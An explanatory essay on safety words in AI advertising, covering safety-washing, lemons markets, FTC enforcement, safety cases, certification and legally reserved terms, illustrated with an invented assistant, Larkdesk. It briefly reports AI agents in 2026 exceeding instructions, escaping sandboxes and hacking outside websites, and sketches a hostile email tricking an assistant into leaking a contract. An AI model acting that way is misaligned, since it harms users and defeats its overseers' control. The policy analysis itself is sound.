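# Safety Words in AI Marketing and the Case for Standardized Security Terms

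## What AI sellers mean by "sandboxed", "guardrailed", "private" and "aligned"

Companies that sell AI assistants often describe them as "sandboxed", "guardrailed", "private" or "aligned". A sandbox is an environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact. A guardrail is a filter, rule or refusal behaviour that developers add to stop an AI system from producing certain outputs or taking certain actions. "Private" concerns who can read a user's data, how long the company keeps it and what the company does with it. An "aligned" model acts as somebody intends, but writers disagree on whether that is the developer, the user or society. Advertisers usually have one line, which is too short for the page of detail engineers can use to narrow each word.

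Suppose a company runs this advertisement for an invented office assistant called Larkdesk:

> Give Larkdesk your inbox, your calendar and your files. It's sandboxed, guardrailed, private and aligned, so you can get on with your day.

A cautious buyer and a trusting buyer could take very different things from it.

| Word | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed | Code that Larkdesk writes runs in a separate environment, which may still have internet access. | Nothing Larkdesk does can damage or leak the buyer's files. |
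| Guardrailed | A filter checks some requests and replies against a list of forbidden content. | Larkdesk will not produce harmful output or take a harmful action, whatever anyone types. |
| Private | The company does not train its models on customers' messages. | Nobody except the buyer can ever read the messages, and deleted messages are gone. |
| Aligned | The developer trained the model to follow instructions and company policy. | The model reliably does what the buyer would want, even when nobody is checking. |

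Larkdesk could meet all four weak readings and fail all four strong ones. Its sandbox, for example, can work as designed and still leave the buyer exposed. Larkdesk has permission to send email from the buyer's account. If a stranger's message tricks it into forwarding a contract, the leak goes out through that permission, and the sandbox around its code doesn't stop it. Security engineers avoid this ambiguity by writing a threat model, which states which attackers or failures a protection should withstand. The advertisement has none, so the buyer has to guess what the sandbox protects against.

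"Private" covers several questions, and a company can answer one well without addressing the rest. "Aligned" doesn't specify whose wishes the model follows. An employer who pays for Larkdesk may want it to flag staff who are looking for other jobs, but the staff presumably do not, so a model that obeys the employer could be called either aligned or misaligned.

### Presence, degree and outcome

Much of the confusion comes from mixing up three kinds of claim. A seller who calls Larkdesk "guardrailed" may mean only that it has a filter, which an auditor can confirm by inspecting the system. The seller may instead mean that the filter works to some degree, such as blocking 99 of 100 forbidden requests in a test. To check that, an auditor needs the test requests, the product version and the threat model. A buyer, though, may take the word as a promise about outcomes, namely that Larkdesk will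 never send an abusive message or wipe a folder. An auditor can't prove that with any finite number of tests, but could disprove it by finding a single failure.

A filter that blocks nearly every forbidden request can still fail against a persistent attacker. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so assuming independence probably understates their chance of success.

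The word "sandboxed" can cover three different claims without anyone lying. An engineer writes in a design document that the team runs generated code in a sandbox. A copywriter shortens this to "sandboxed for your protection", which suggests that the sandbox is effective. The buyer concludes that their files are safe. If something goes wrong, the company can say it claimed only what the engineer wrote.

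Advertising law has terms for parts of this sequence. An implied claim is something an advertisement leads a reasonable buyer to believe without stating it. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), sometimes asks for outside evidence that reasonable consumers take the implied meaning, and it treats some omissions as misleading. According to FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, the agency reads words, phrases and pictures together, as a typical person would. Puffery is praise so vague that the law treats it as opinion. Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2022), a law firm's handbook, gives the example of a restaurant that boasts of the best pizza in the world.

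Substantiation is the evidence an advertiser must hold before making a factual claim. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC applies this requirement to both express and implied claims that make objective assertions about the product. So a company that can prove only that a sandbox exists may still lack evidence for what its advertisement implies. "Aligned" is harder to classify, because a judge could plausibly take it as either a factual statement about how a model behaves or a boast too vague to require evidence.

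### Where "safety-washing" comes from

Safety-washing means making a product or company look safer than it is through words, seals or metrics, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022), a short post on the discussion site LessWrong, brought the word to AI safety forums. Scholl modeled the term on greenwashing, which means making a company or product look kinder to the environment than it is. The post opens with the oil company Chevron, which spends little on maintaining a two-acre butterfly preserve and many millions on advertising it. Scholl traced the story to a single book and warned that it might mislead. Scholl argued that as AI alignment drew more money and attention, more people would have reason to present their projects as friendlier to alignment than they were. The post's example was a new company that planned to train models to operate every software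 interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

Scholl probably did not coin the word. In the comments under *Safetywashing*, one reader recalled hearing it often while working on AI ethics in 2018. Scholl replied that a search before publication had turned up little.

Six months later, Vaintrob (2023), in *Beware safety-washing*, added a second analogy, humanewashing, in which meat and egg producers put pictures of rustic farms and the word "humane" on products from factory farms. Vaintrob described several ways an AI company might do the equivalent. It could use whichever definition of safety is most convenient, show journalists a safety team that has little power, or say "safety" when it means that a chatbot avoids hateful language. Of the harms Vaintrob listed, the most important for advertising is the loss of incentive, because a company that wins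 customers' approval with a label has less reason to spend money on safety itself.

The analogy with greenwashing is weaker in one respect, because an inspector can measure a factory's emissions or walk through a chicken shed, but specialists have not settled what an inspector of AI should look for. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from the dominant definition in safety engineering, that a safe system poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They describe how "safety" in AI has expanded to cover other kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing. They see benefits in this, since a wider concept pushes developers to look for more kinds of harm. But it also means that two people can call the same product safe in good faith and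 mean different risks. An accusation of safety-washing therefore needs to name the property that the company overstated. Otherwise it may amount to a disagreement about which risks matter.

Researchers have since applied the word "safetywashing" to measurement. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used it in *Safetywashing* to describe benchmarks that mostly track a model's general capability. *Safety Washing*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, presents the term as its own and applies it to evaluations that overestimate how safe language models are.

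"AI washing" is different from safety washing. *AI Washing*, a 2026 article by Fernandes, Glonina and colleagues for the International Trademark Association, defines it as overstating or misrepresenting the use of AI in a product. The article cites the shopping app Nate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission alleges that Nate's founder raised money for an AI that completed purchases, while contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere entered the orders by hand. An AI-washed product has less AI, or less capable AI, than the seller claims, whereas a safety-washed product lacks the protection that the seller advertises, though its AI may be very powerful.

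Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, uses "AI washing" more broadly, to include an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. The narrower usage is more practical because AI washing and safety-washing call for different investigations. Exposing AI washing requires finding out who or what did the work, while exposing safety-washing requires an attack, a leak or a test.

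### Why buyers cannot check for themselves

A buyer can tell within a day whether Larkdesk writes decent emails, but might use it for years without finding out whether it is private, because customers can't see when one of the seller's employees reads a message. Economists call a product a credence good when buyers can't judge its quality even after using it.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows what can happen to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Its example is second-hand cars, where "lemon" is American slang for a bad one. The same reasoning applies to AI assistants. Suppose buyers would pay $100 a year for a well-protected assistant and $20 for a poorly protected one, and that the first costs $70 to provide and the second $10. Both makers advertise with the same four words, so buyers can only offer a price that reflects the average quality.

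If 20% of the assistants are poor, that price is 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $20 = $84. The careful maker earns $14 per customer and the careless maker earns $74, which tempts more firms to be careless. Once more than 37.5% of the assistants are poor, the price falls below the careful maker's cost of $70, and at 50% it is $60. Careful makers then leave or cut their protection, and when buyers realise that only poor assistants remain, the price drops to $20. Many customers would still pay $100 for a product that costs $70 to provide, but nobody sells it. Akerlof counted this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, on top of what cheated buyers lose.

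Something like this has already happened with firewalls. Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, recalled that more than a hundred firewall products competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Buyers could not judge which were more secure, so they chose on qualities they could see, and the winners were easy to set up and did not annoy people. This is one expert's recollection rather than a controlled study, but it fits the theory well.

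*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested the buyers' side of the argument with 330 people. In each of 30 rounds, participants either judged a skin image, loan application or hotel review themselves or handed the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, and nobody told participants how many.

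People without any quality information overestimated the number of lemons when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine, and their estimates did not improve significantly with practice. An accuracy label helped, even though a third of the lemons also carried a high score. It raised earnings by about 36 coins per ten-round task when the pool had three lemons, a little more than the reward for one extra correct answer. The gain was about 24 coins with six lemons, and Erlei and colleagues found no significant gain with nine.

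The experiment held prices fixed, so it could not show whether good sellers would leave the market. Participants found out after every round whether the answer had been right. Someone who buys a "private" or "sandboxed" assistant gets no such feedback and would presumably learn even less.

Akerlof pointed out that institutions grow up to counter the problem, among them guarantees, brand names, licences and certification. Four such devices come up in proposals for AI:

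- A technical standard is a published document in which a standards body fixes definitions, requirements or test methods.
- Certification is a third party's statement that a product or organisation meets a stated standard.
- A label is a mark or short notice that sums up a product's tested or declared properties for buyers.
- A reserved word is one that the law allows in marketing only when the product meets a stated condition.

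These devices work best when somebody knows the truth about the product or can easily find it out. In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) doubts that anybody does in security. The owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps, but checking that it stops burglars is much harder, because a hired burglar may be incompetent or dishonest, and a real one looks for whatever gap the last test missed. Grigg concludes that the seller is often as ignorant as the buyer, which would make Akerlof's model the wrong one. Grigg acknowledges that the evidence for this is anecdotal.

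For AI assistants, the answer probably depends on the word. Larkdesk's maker knows whether it keeps customers' messages for thirty days, so Akerlof's model fits "private", and buyers would learn something from a duty to disclose. But the maker doesn't know how its guardrails would hold up against an attack nobody has tried yet, so buyers would learn little from disclosure about "guardrailed" until somebody had run the tests.

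## The case for relying on general consumer law and published test results

Some people who dislike loose safety words don't want official definitions for them either. The FTC's leaders argue that the general ban on deceptive selling already covers false claims about AI. Another objection, from safety engineering, is that a single word leaves out the conditions on which protection depends, so sellers should publish test results instead.

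### Policing deception case by case

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It names no specific technology, which its defenders consider a strength. TechNewsWorld's *AI Washing Could Take Customers to Cleaners* cites Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington policy research group, who argues that existing consumer law can handle false AI claims like any others, because what matters is whether they deceive someone into buying.

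Christopher Mufarrige, who directs the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, made the fullest recent case for this approach in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026). Mufarrige cited Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98.3% accurate. The FTC did not need a legal definition of "accurate" to allege that the company's own tests had put the figure at 53.2% for non-academic text.

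Mufarrige also gave an economic reason for restraint. Information is costly, and buyers don't need all of it, since people can drive a car without knowing how its engine works. A missing detail becomes a legal problem only when it misleads reasonable buyers about something that affects their choices, a requirement lawyers call materiality. Mufarrige, who was speaking personally, would still accept narrow rules where Congress has given the agency authority and strong evidence shows a clearly defined market failure. The FTC has started work on one such rule, about rental fees. By Mufarrige's standard, anyone who wants a legal definition of "sandboxed" would first have to show that the word misleads people often enough to matter.

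Federal policy has moved in the same direction. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025), the White House told the FTC to review investigations begun under the previous administration. It also told the agency to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

That December the agency cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant. The previous commissioners had objected that customers could use the tool to mass-produce fake reviews. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the new commissioners replied that the complaint had not alleged that anyone used such a review, and that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and paper. They promised to keep pursuing companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

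The law firm Skadden called the result a "dual approach" in *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence And Enforcement* (2026). The FTC has cut back on cases about what an AI product can do, but still brings cases about sellers' false statements. DiResta (2026) found the same pattern in later cases in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*. The cutback affects safety words less than it might seem, because falsely calling a product "private" is the kind of false statement the FTC still pursues.

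Supporters can also point to the FTC's speed. In 2026 AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had exceeded their instructions, got onto the internet and hacked outside websites. On 30 September the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to the Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* cites reports that the inquiry covers agents operating outside their sandboxes. The FTC could open the investigation without waiting for a legislature to define "sandbox", although an investigation does not establish that any company broke the law.

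Five days earlier, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had said that this was not the time for new laws and that companies should not blame a tool for doing what someone told it to do. He added that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan therefore expects companies to need detailed logs showing who authorised a task and what limits applied, and calls this a de facto federal standard. If so, case-by-case enforcement also produces standards, but companies have to infer them from speeches.

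The same flexibility worries critics. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that a company may be deceiving users if it steers its AI's answers toward undisclosed goals. Inside Privacy (2026) explains that this includes changes made to comply with a state law, unless the company discloses them prominently. The reasoning might help against misleading claims that a model is "aligned", since it concerns whose goals the model secretly serves. But Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 plan to limit television advertisements for sugary food, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

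States could also define these terms, but the administration is trying to limit state regulation of AI. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), a December 2025 executive order created a process for identifying state AI laws to challenge. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a national standard that would override some of them. A state that restricted the word "private" in AI advertising might therefore have to defend its law in court.

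Case-by-case enforcement depends on an able and willing enforcer. In December 2025 only two of the FTC's five seats had members, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). The FTC vacated its Rytr order after about a year. Skadden found only one or two other times in two decades when the agency cancelled a final order on its own initiative, but companies have little guidance on which orders are at risk. Fenwick's *Trump Administration Releases Sweeping AI Action Plan* notes that this is because the plan never defines an "undue burden".

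The approach also works only if somebody discovers the false claim. Workado had an internal test that contradicted its advertisement, but a company that never tested its guardrails has no such document for investigators to find. The claim must also be specific enough to prove false. Manish Jain of the research firm Info-Tech told TechNewsWorld that regulators can regulate fraud but "can't easily regulate hype", and a seller could well defend the word "aligned" as hype.

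Finally, the claim has to matter to buyers. Mufarrige thinks privacy claims may often fail this test, because people tend to choose products on price and function, but makes an exception for products that sellers advertise as private. Larkdesk is advertised as private, so the exception probably applies to it.

### Measurements instead of words

The objection from safety engineering would apply even if enforcement were perfect, because whether a product is secure depends on the threat model. Larkdesk's sandbox might contain code that malfunctions by accident but not code that an attacker wrote to escape, so answering "Is it sandboxed?" with a plain yes or no is misleading.

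The answer can also change from month to month. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI with aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification. Developers keep retraining AI systems and giving them new tools. Many products also run on another company's model, which may change without notice. Any of these changes can invalidate earlier evidence.

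People who take this view want sellers to publish measurements. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts of a stated kind to break out of Larkdesk's sandbox, and all of them fail. The testers can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such attempts would succeed. Unlike the word "sandboxed", this result shows buyers what the testers tried and how hard they tried, but it doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. Developers often publish results like this in a system card, a document they release with a model.

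The Action Plan recommends that regulators explore using evaluations when they apply existing law to AI. This fits well with general consumer law, since test results would serve as evidence for deciding whether a seller broke the ban on deception.

A safety case goes further than a list of results. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long written them. Lee and colleagues describe a form with three parts. The claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, the evidence is facts such as test results, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

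For AI, the claim is usually conditional. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is a system that "can execute only whitelisted tools within its isolated environment", where "whitelisted" means approved in advance. To turn "Larkdesk is sandboxed" into a claim of this kind, its maker would have to name the version, the limit and the threat:

> When Larkdesk 4.2 runs code, that code can use only the twelve tools on our published list, even if a hostile email has tricked the model that wrote it.

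The maker might argue that the environment enforces the list and the model cannot change it, so an attacker gains nothing extra by tricking the model. As evidence, the maker could offer an inspection of the settings and the results of an exercise in which testers planted hostile emails and tried to reach a thirteenth tool. The safety case should also state what would make it out of date, such as a new version or an added tool.

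This claim is narrower than "sandboxed" but far more useful, because a buyer who sees "send email" among the twelve tools can tell that a tricked Larkdesk could still forward a contract to a stranger.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish limits built into a system's design from limits that depend on the model's own behaviour. A filter outside the model that blocks requests is a design limit, and an auditor can inspect it. If the model refuses because of its training, there is no comparable setting to check, so the evidence would have to come mostly from people trying to make it misbehave. "Guardrailed" covers both cases, so readers can't tell from the word which kind of limit a system has.

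Safety cases for AI are still immature. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, a few of which were about safety arguments in general, and found recurring weaknesses. Authors often argued that a system was no worse than some baseline without establishing how safe the baseline was. Many did not state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence was. At most 10% of the studies linked claims to monitoring after release. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, describes the science of evaluating AI capabilities as "still in its infancy". Replacing words with measurements requires measurements that are good enough, and for many properties they may not be.

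This case also assumes that companies will publish results that make them look bad. In September 2026, technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Former FTC chair Lina Khan dismissed it a few days later, calling big tech's self-regulation "a proven failure" (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*). Zweifel-Keegan is more hopeful because the FTC can take action against companies that break public commitments.

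Published test results also help only if people use them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation now publishes evaluations of AI models, but the Wilson Center's audit, which ran to late August 2026, found no public record of how federal agencies use them in procurement or other decisions. If agencies with specialist staff make no visible use of these reports, few people choosing an AI office assistant are likely to read one. Buyers in Erlei and colleagues' experiment benefited from quality information, but they received it as a simple accuracy label. Somebody would have to shorten a safety case before it could work the same way, and that could lose important detail, as happened when "we run generated code in a sandbox" became "sandboxed".

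Measurements still need shared definitions. Lee and colleagues complain that one team's "robustness claim" can mean something quite different from another's, and they propose a shared classification. If two companies each report no escapes in 1,000 attempts, buyers learn little unless the companies agree on what counts as an escape. This need for a common vocabulary is probably the best reply to the measurement view.

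### Frozen definitions, legal shields and small firms

Both groups fear that a definition will stay fixed while the technology changes. A committee that defined "sandboxed" for chatbots running short scripts might not have considered agents that browse the web and send email for hours. Its definition could favour an old design and deny the word to a company with better protection. The best reply is that a definition can specify what the seller must disclose without specifying the technology. A law could allow "sandboxed" only beside a statement of what the code can read, change and contact, with a product version and a test date. That requirement would become outdated slowly. It would suit "aligned" less well, because there is no agreed list of facts that a seller should disclose.

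They also fear that a definition will protect sellers who follow only its wording. Larkdesk's maker could isolate the code as the law required, leak a contract through the email tool and cite its compliance as a defence. But legislators can make the definition a minimum requirement and still apply the ban on deception to sellers who meet it. The FTC already takes this position in health care. According to *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)*, a law firm's newsletter, Ferguson warned 24 health care companies by letter that complying with another agency's price disclosure rules would not protect them from liability under the FTC Act. A court could reject the agency's view, so a legislature that wanted this result should write it into the statute.

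The third fear is that certification would cost small firms too much. Suppose it costs $50,000 a year and a careful maker earns $30 from each customer before paying for it. A firm with a million customers would pay 5 cents per customer, but a firm with 1,000 would pay $50 per customer and lose money. The smaller firm would need about 1,670 customers to break even. Large firms might welcome such a rule. Ferguson has warned against listening only to established companies about how to regulate them, and Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports his doubts about AI companies that request safety regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law.

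Supporters of defined terms can answer that a seller who doesn't use the word need not pay for the certificate. An unknown firm may also gain more from a trusted mark than a famous one would, because it has no reputation to offer buyers instead. Under case-by-case enforcement, small firms must pay lawyers to predict what the FTC will object to. Measurements could cost even more. If Larkdesk changed every month and each change required another $50,000 test, its maker would spend $600,000 a year and need 20,000 customers to break even.

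## The case for defined terms, certified labels and words reserved by law

Supporters of standardized safety terms agree that somebody should test what sellers promise, but they would rather give the words fixed meanings than replace them with test results.

Supporters of standardized security terms disagree about how to standardize them. Some want specialists to settle the definitions. Others want an outside body to check each product and award a visible mark. Still others want the law to keep certain words out of advertisements unless the product qualifies for them.

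### Shared technical definitions

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that even specialists use "AI security" to mean different things, either protecting AI systems from hackers or AI's effect on national security. They think such confusion causes funders, researchers and officials to miss chances to work together and harms public debate.

Staff of the security company Irregular and the policy institute RAND led the work on this agenda. They suggest modest projects, such as a regularly updated glossary that lists rival definitions side by side and a review of ambiguous wording in AI laws. They also want researchers to test whether new definitions improve people's understanding. This matters for advertising because a definition that satisfies engineers could still mislead buyers. Each term could have one definition for the public and a more exact one for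 researchers.

The agenda ranks a standard taxonomy ninth among its ten most cost-effective measures. The ranking began with five interviews, which helped produce a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort involved, and researchers counted how many groups were already doing the work. They then calculated:

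> cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project, so the formula splits the credit equally among everyone working on the problem.

Before averaging, the researchers converted the ratings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, which gives one enthusiast a lot of influence. A project that nine experts rate 3 and a tenth rates 5 averages 10.9, higher than the 10 for a project that all ten rate 4.

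The taxonomy scored 15.2 for importance, less than half the score of the project ranked tenth on that measure. It ranks tenth by raw cost-effectiveness when the list includes a project to develop auditing protocols for AI companies, which the printed version leaves out. The experts rated the auditing project more important than the taxonomy, and its cost-effectiveness score was more than three times as high (1.74 against 0.51). Irregular sells audits, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. The ranking gives some support to defining terms, but the panel was small and rated auditing much higher.

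Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make a harsher argument. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In their account the words already had settled meanings in safety engineering, and AI developers loosened them. They call this "safety revisionism" and give several examples:

- Engineers define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". AI developers often use the word for alignment, or for limits on what a model can do. But a system can follow its developer's intentions exactly and still hurt someone.
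- In cybersecurity, red-teaming is a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. In AI it has come to mean probing a model for harmful output.
- A safety case traditionally shows that a system meets a risk threshold that somebody has already set. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Google DeepMind for deriving targets from the safety case itself, which blurs the line between setting a threshold and meeting it.

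They worry that officials will take the old words as a sign that systems meet the old standards, and so approve systems with only "a veneer of safety". They are writing about military and other safety-critical equipment, where officials at least have engineers to consult. People who buy an AI office assistant usually don't, so a borrowed safety term could mislead them more easily.

Khlaaf and Myers West want safety terms defined by numbers that democratic institutions choose. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, experts estimate risks and society decides how much risk to accept.

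Proponents cite a scale that grades protective systems by how often they fail when needed. Systems at the lowest level fail 1% to 10% of the time, and those at the highest fail 0.001% to 0.01% of the time. A Larkdesk filter that blocked 99 of 100 forbidden requests would have the best failure rate allowed in the lowest level. The comparison is loose because Larkdesk's filter faces deliberate attackers, but a buyer would still learn more from a graded term than from "guardrailed".

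Some safety engineers don't want the old meanings back. Fearnley and Habli, for example, saw some benefit in a wider idea of safety. Gekker and colleagues warn against standardising too early and against using definitions to hide disagreements. A glossary that followed their advice would list several meanings of "aligned" and leave open whose wishes count.

### Independent checks and a visible mark

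A definition doesn't stop anyone from lying. If specialists agreed on what "sandboxed" means, Larkdesk's maker could still call its product sandboxed without meeting the definition, and buyers would be no better able to tell whether the claim was true.

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue for independent certification. They write that developers should test their own models but "cannot earn trust through self-attestation". They compare AI with cars, whose buyers rely on safety tests and certificates rather than the dealer's word. In-house safety teams are no substitute, because a company can cut them while outsiders see little of it. Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, and Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division.

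They make Akerlof's economic argument and add that even professional investors struggle to tell careful firms from careless ones. They cite a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess risk as good.

Supporters of certified labels also argue against relying on companies to publish their test results. A company that documents a weakness gives that information to regulators, competitors and anyone who wants to sue, while a rival that keeps quiet runs none of these risks. A certifier could review the same evidence and publish a grade instead.

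*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes third-party assessment of leading AI companies, offers another way to protect candid firms. A company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and fixes it could receive a lower penalty or even immunity, except in serious or bad-faith cases. This would encourage audits, but it would also give sellers a form of the legal protection that opponents of official definitions fear.

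Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten existing instruments, including laws, technical standards and company toolkits. Six gave the market no signal, and only one, a Swiss label, gave a strong one. The researchers propose a tiered scheme that would assess the product as people use it, not just the underlying model. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many responsible companies already produce. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence, including proof that the product benefits people.

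Proof of benefit seems unnecessary for safety words. A certifier can check whether Larkdesk's code stays inside its sandbox without deciding whether Larkdesk benefits anyone. Requiring proof of benefit as well would make the certificate slower to issue and easier to dispute.

They concede that many buyers care more about price, convenience, speed or brand than about trustworthiness. They therefore propose building the certificate into procurement rules, insurance pricing and investors' checks. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies handle customer data, which became nearly compulsory once large customers refused to buy without it. That approach works for a company with a purchasing department, but a household choosing an assistant for its email would benefit only if the certificate led the maker to improve the product for everyone.

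People who work with labels seem to prefer an outside issuer. An unbiased third party was the most popular choice in the interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025). One interviewee wanted something central so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Another distinguished trust in AI in general from trust in a label about a model's performance. A buyer who missed that difference could think a certificate for Larkdesk's sandbox covered the whole product.

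### Words that a product has to earn

A voluntary certificate leaves uncertified sellers free to use the same word. Larkdesk's maker could spend months getting its sandbox certified while a competitor just added "sandboxed" to its website. Larkdesk's maker could instead drop the word and describe the sandbox accurately, but "code can use only these twelve tools" sounds weaker than "sandboxed", and customers might switch to the competitor that promised more. Sellers might all be willing to use precise language if the others did, but none wants to go first.

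Supporters of reserved words want a law that binds every seller at once. Consumer groups doubt that the industry will act on its own. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) rejects the claim that technology companies' self-regulation is enough, and complains that "AI" has become a catch-all for everything from the simplest algorithms to the most complex systems.

Reserving a word also makes enforcement simpler. In an ordinary deception case, the agency has to show what reasonable buyers took the word to mean, that the claim was false in that sense, and that it mattered to them. If the law reserves the word, the agency mainly has to show that the seller used it and that the product didn't meet the legal condition for using it.

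Britain has applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, which depend on AI. The UK Department for Transport's public consultation *Automated vehicles* (2025) proposed reserving certain terms for authorised vehicles to "help prevent misunderstanding". The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2025) backed the idea because drivers may confuse systems that assist them with systems that drive for them. In July 2026 the government published rules that reserve "self-driving", "driverless" and similar terms, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* (2026).

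California has long barred unqualified people from calling themselves doctors or nurses, because patients trust those titles. The old law explicitly covered only individuals and corporations that posed as medical providers, according to *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. AB 489, now in force, extends the ban to AI products whose advertising or behaviour falsely implies a health care licence.

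*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model state law from three advocacy groups, comes closest to setting a rule for the word "private". It would forbid any term in a chatbot's advertising, interface or answers that implies the output comes from a licensed professional or is equivalent to a licensed professional's work. The ban "includes any representation that a user's input data or chat log is confidential".

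Unlike the British rule, this one would not let a company earn the right to say "confidential", however well it protected its users' chats. The sentence is also part of a clause about licensed professionals, so a court might apply it only to claims that suggest the secrecy a lawyer or doctor owes. Winters and colleagues drafted the bill with constitutional challenges in mind, after industry groups had sued over other technology laws. A flat ban on a word that could be true seems especially vulnerable to such a challenge.

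There seems to be no comparable proposal for "sandboxed", "guardrailed" or "aligned". One likely reason is that the use of each existing reserved word depends on an official decision. A state board licenses doctors and the British government authorises self-driving vehicles, but no authority approves sandboxes. Supporters of reserving "sandboxed" would have to create an approval process as well as ban unapproved use of the word.

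### Where the proposals need each other and where they clash

For Larkdesk, the proposals could work as successive steps. Specialists would first define "sandboxed" to mean that code the assistant runs can reach only what a published list allows. An independent tester would then try to break that limit and, if it held, certify version 4.2. A law would bar the word from advertisements for any assistant without a current certificate.

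Without a definition, two testers could certify different properties under the same name. Without a tester, those enforcing the law would have to rely on the seller's word, and without the law, careless makers could keep using the term.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe a similar division of labour, in which law sets a minimum, standards turn it into technical detail and certifiers check the result. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law that creates a similar pilot, in which private verification organisations will assess whether AI systems meet safety and governance objectives that the state defines.

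The people behind these proposals would not easily agree on who should write the definitions. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts harm from deliberate misuse as a safety matter. Khlaaf and Myers West object to mixing misuse with the hazards that safety engineers traditionally study. If a blackmailer used Larkdesk to write threatening letters, that would be a safety failure under the first approach but arguably not under the second. Whoever chose the definition would decide which tests the maker had to pay for.

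Aspen Digital's *Defining Technologies of our Time* (2026) warns that lawmakers reuse legal definitions from one law to the next, which has unintended consequences when the original was badly scoped.

They also disagree about timing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want certification now, while the market is still taking shape, because legislation may arrive too late. Khlaaf and Myers West expect agreement on acceptable risk to take years or decades, and they tell governments to abandon "hollow" frameworks for "responsible" and "trustworthy" AI. In their view, an early certificate for trustworthy AI could make thresholds that developers chose for themselves look officially approved. This objection is strongest for broad words such as "safe". A certificate that only confirmed how long Larkdesk keeps messages would not require national agreement on acceptable risk.

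The proposals also differ in how much they compel. A seller can ignore a glossary or decline a voluntary certificate, and a reserved word binds only sellers who want to use it. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a US Senate bill from Senators Curtis and Schiff, would go further by requiring independent audits of certain AI systems to protect children. Compulsory audits could cover a dangerous product that is advertised without any safety claims, which a rule about words cannot do.

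Somebody also has to pay the tester. If Larkdesk's maker chooses and pays the tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient, because being strict may lose it the client. Public funding would remove that pressure but put the cost on taxpayers, including those who never use AI.

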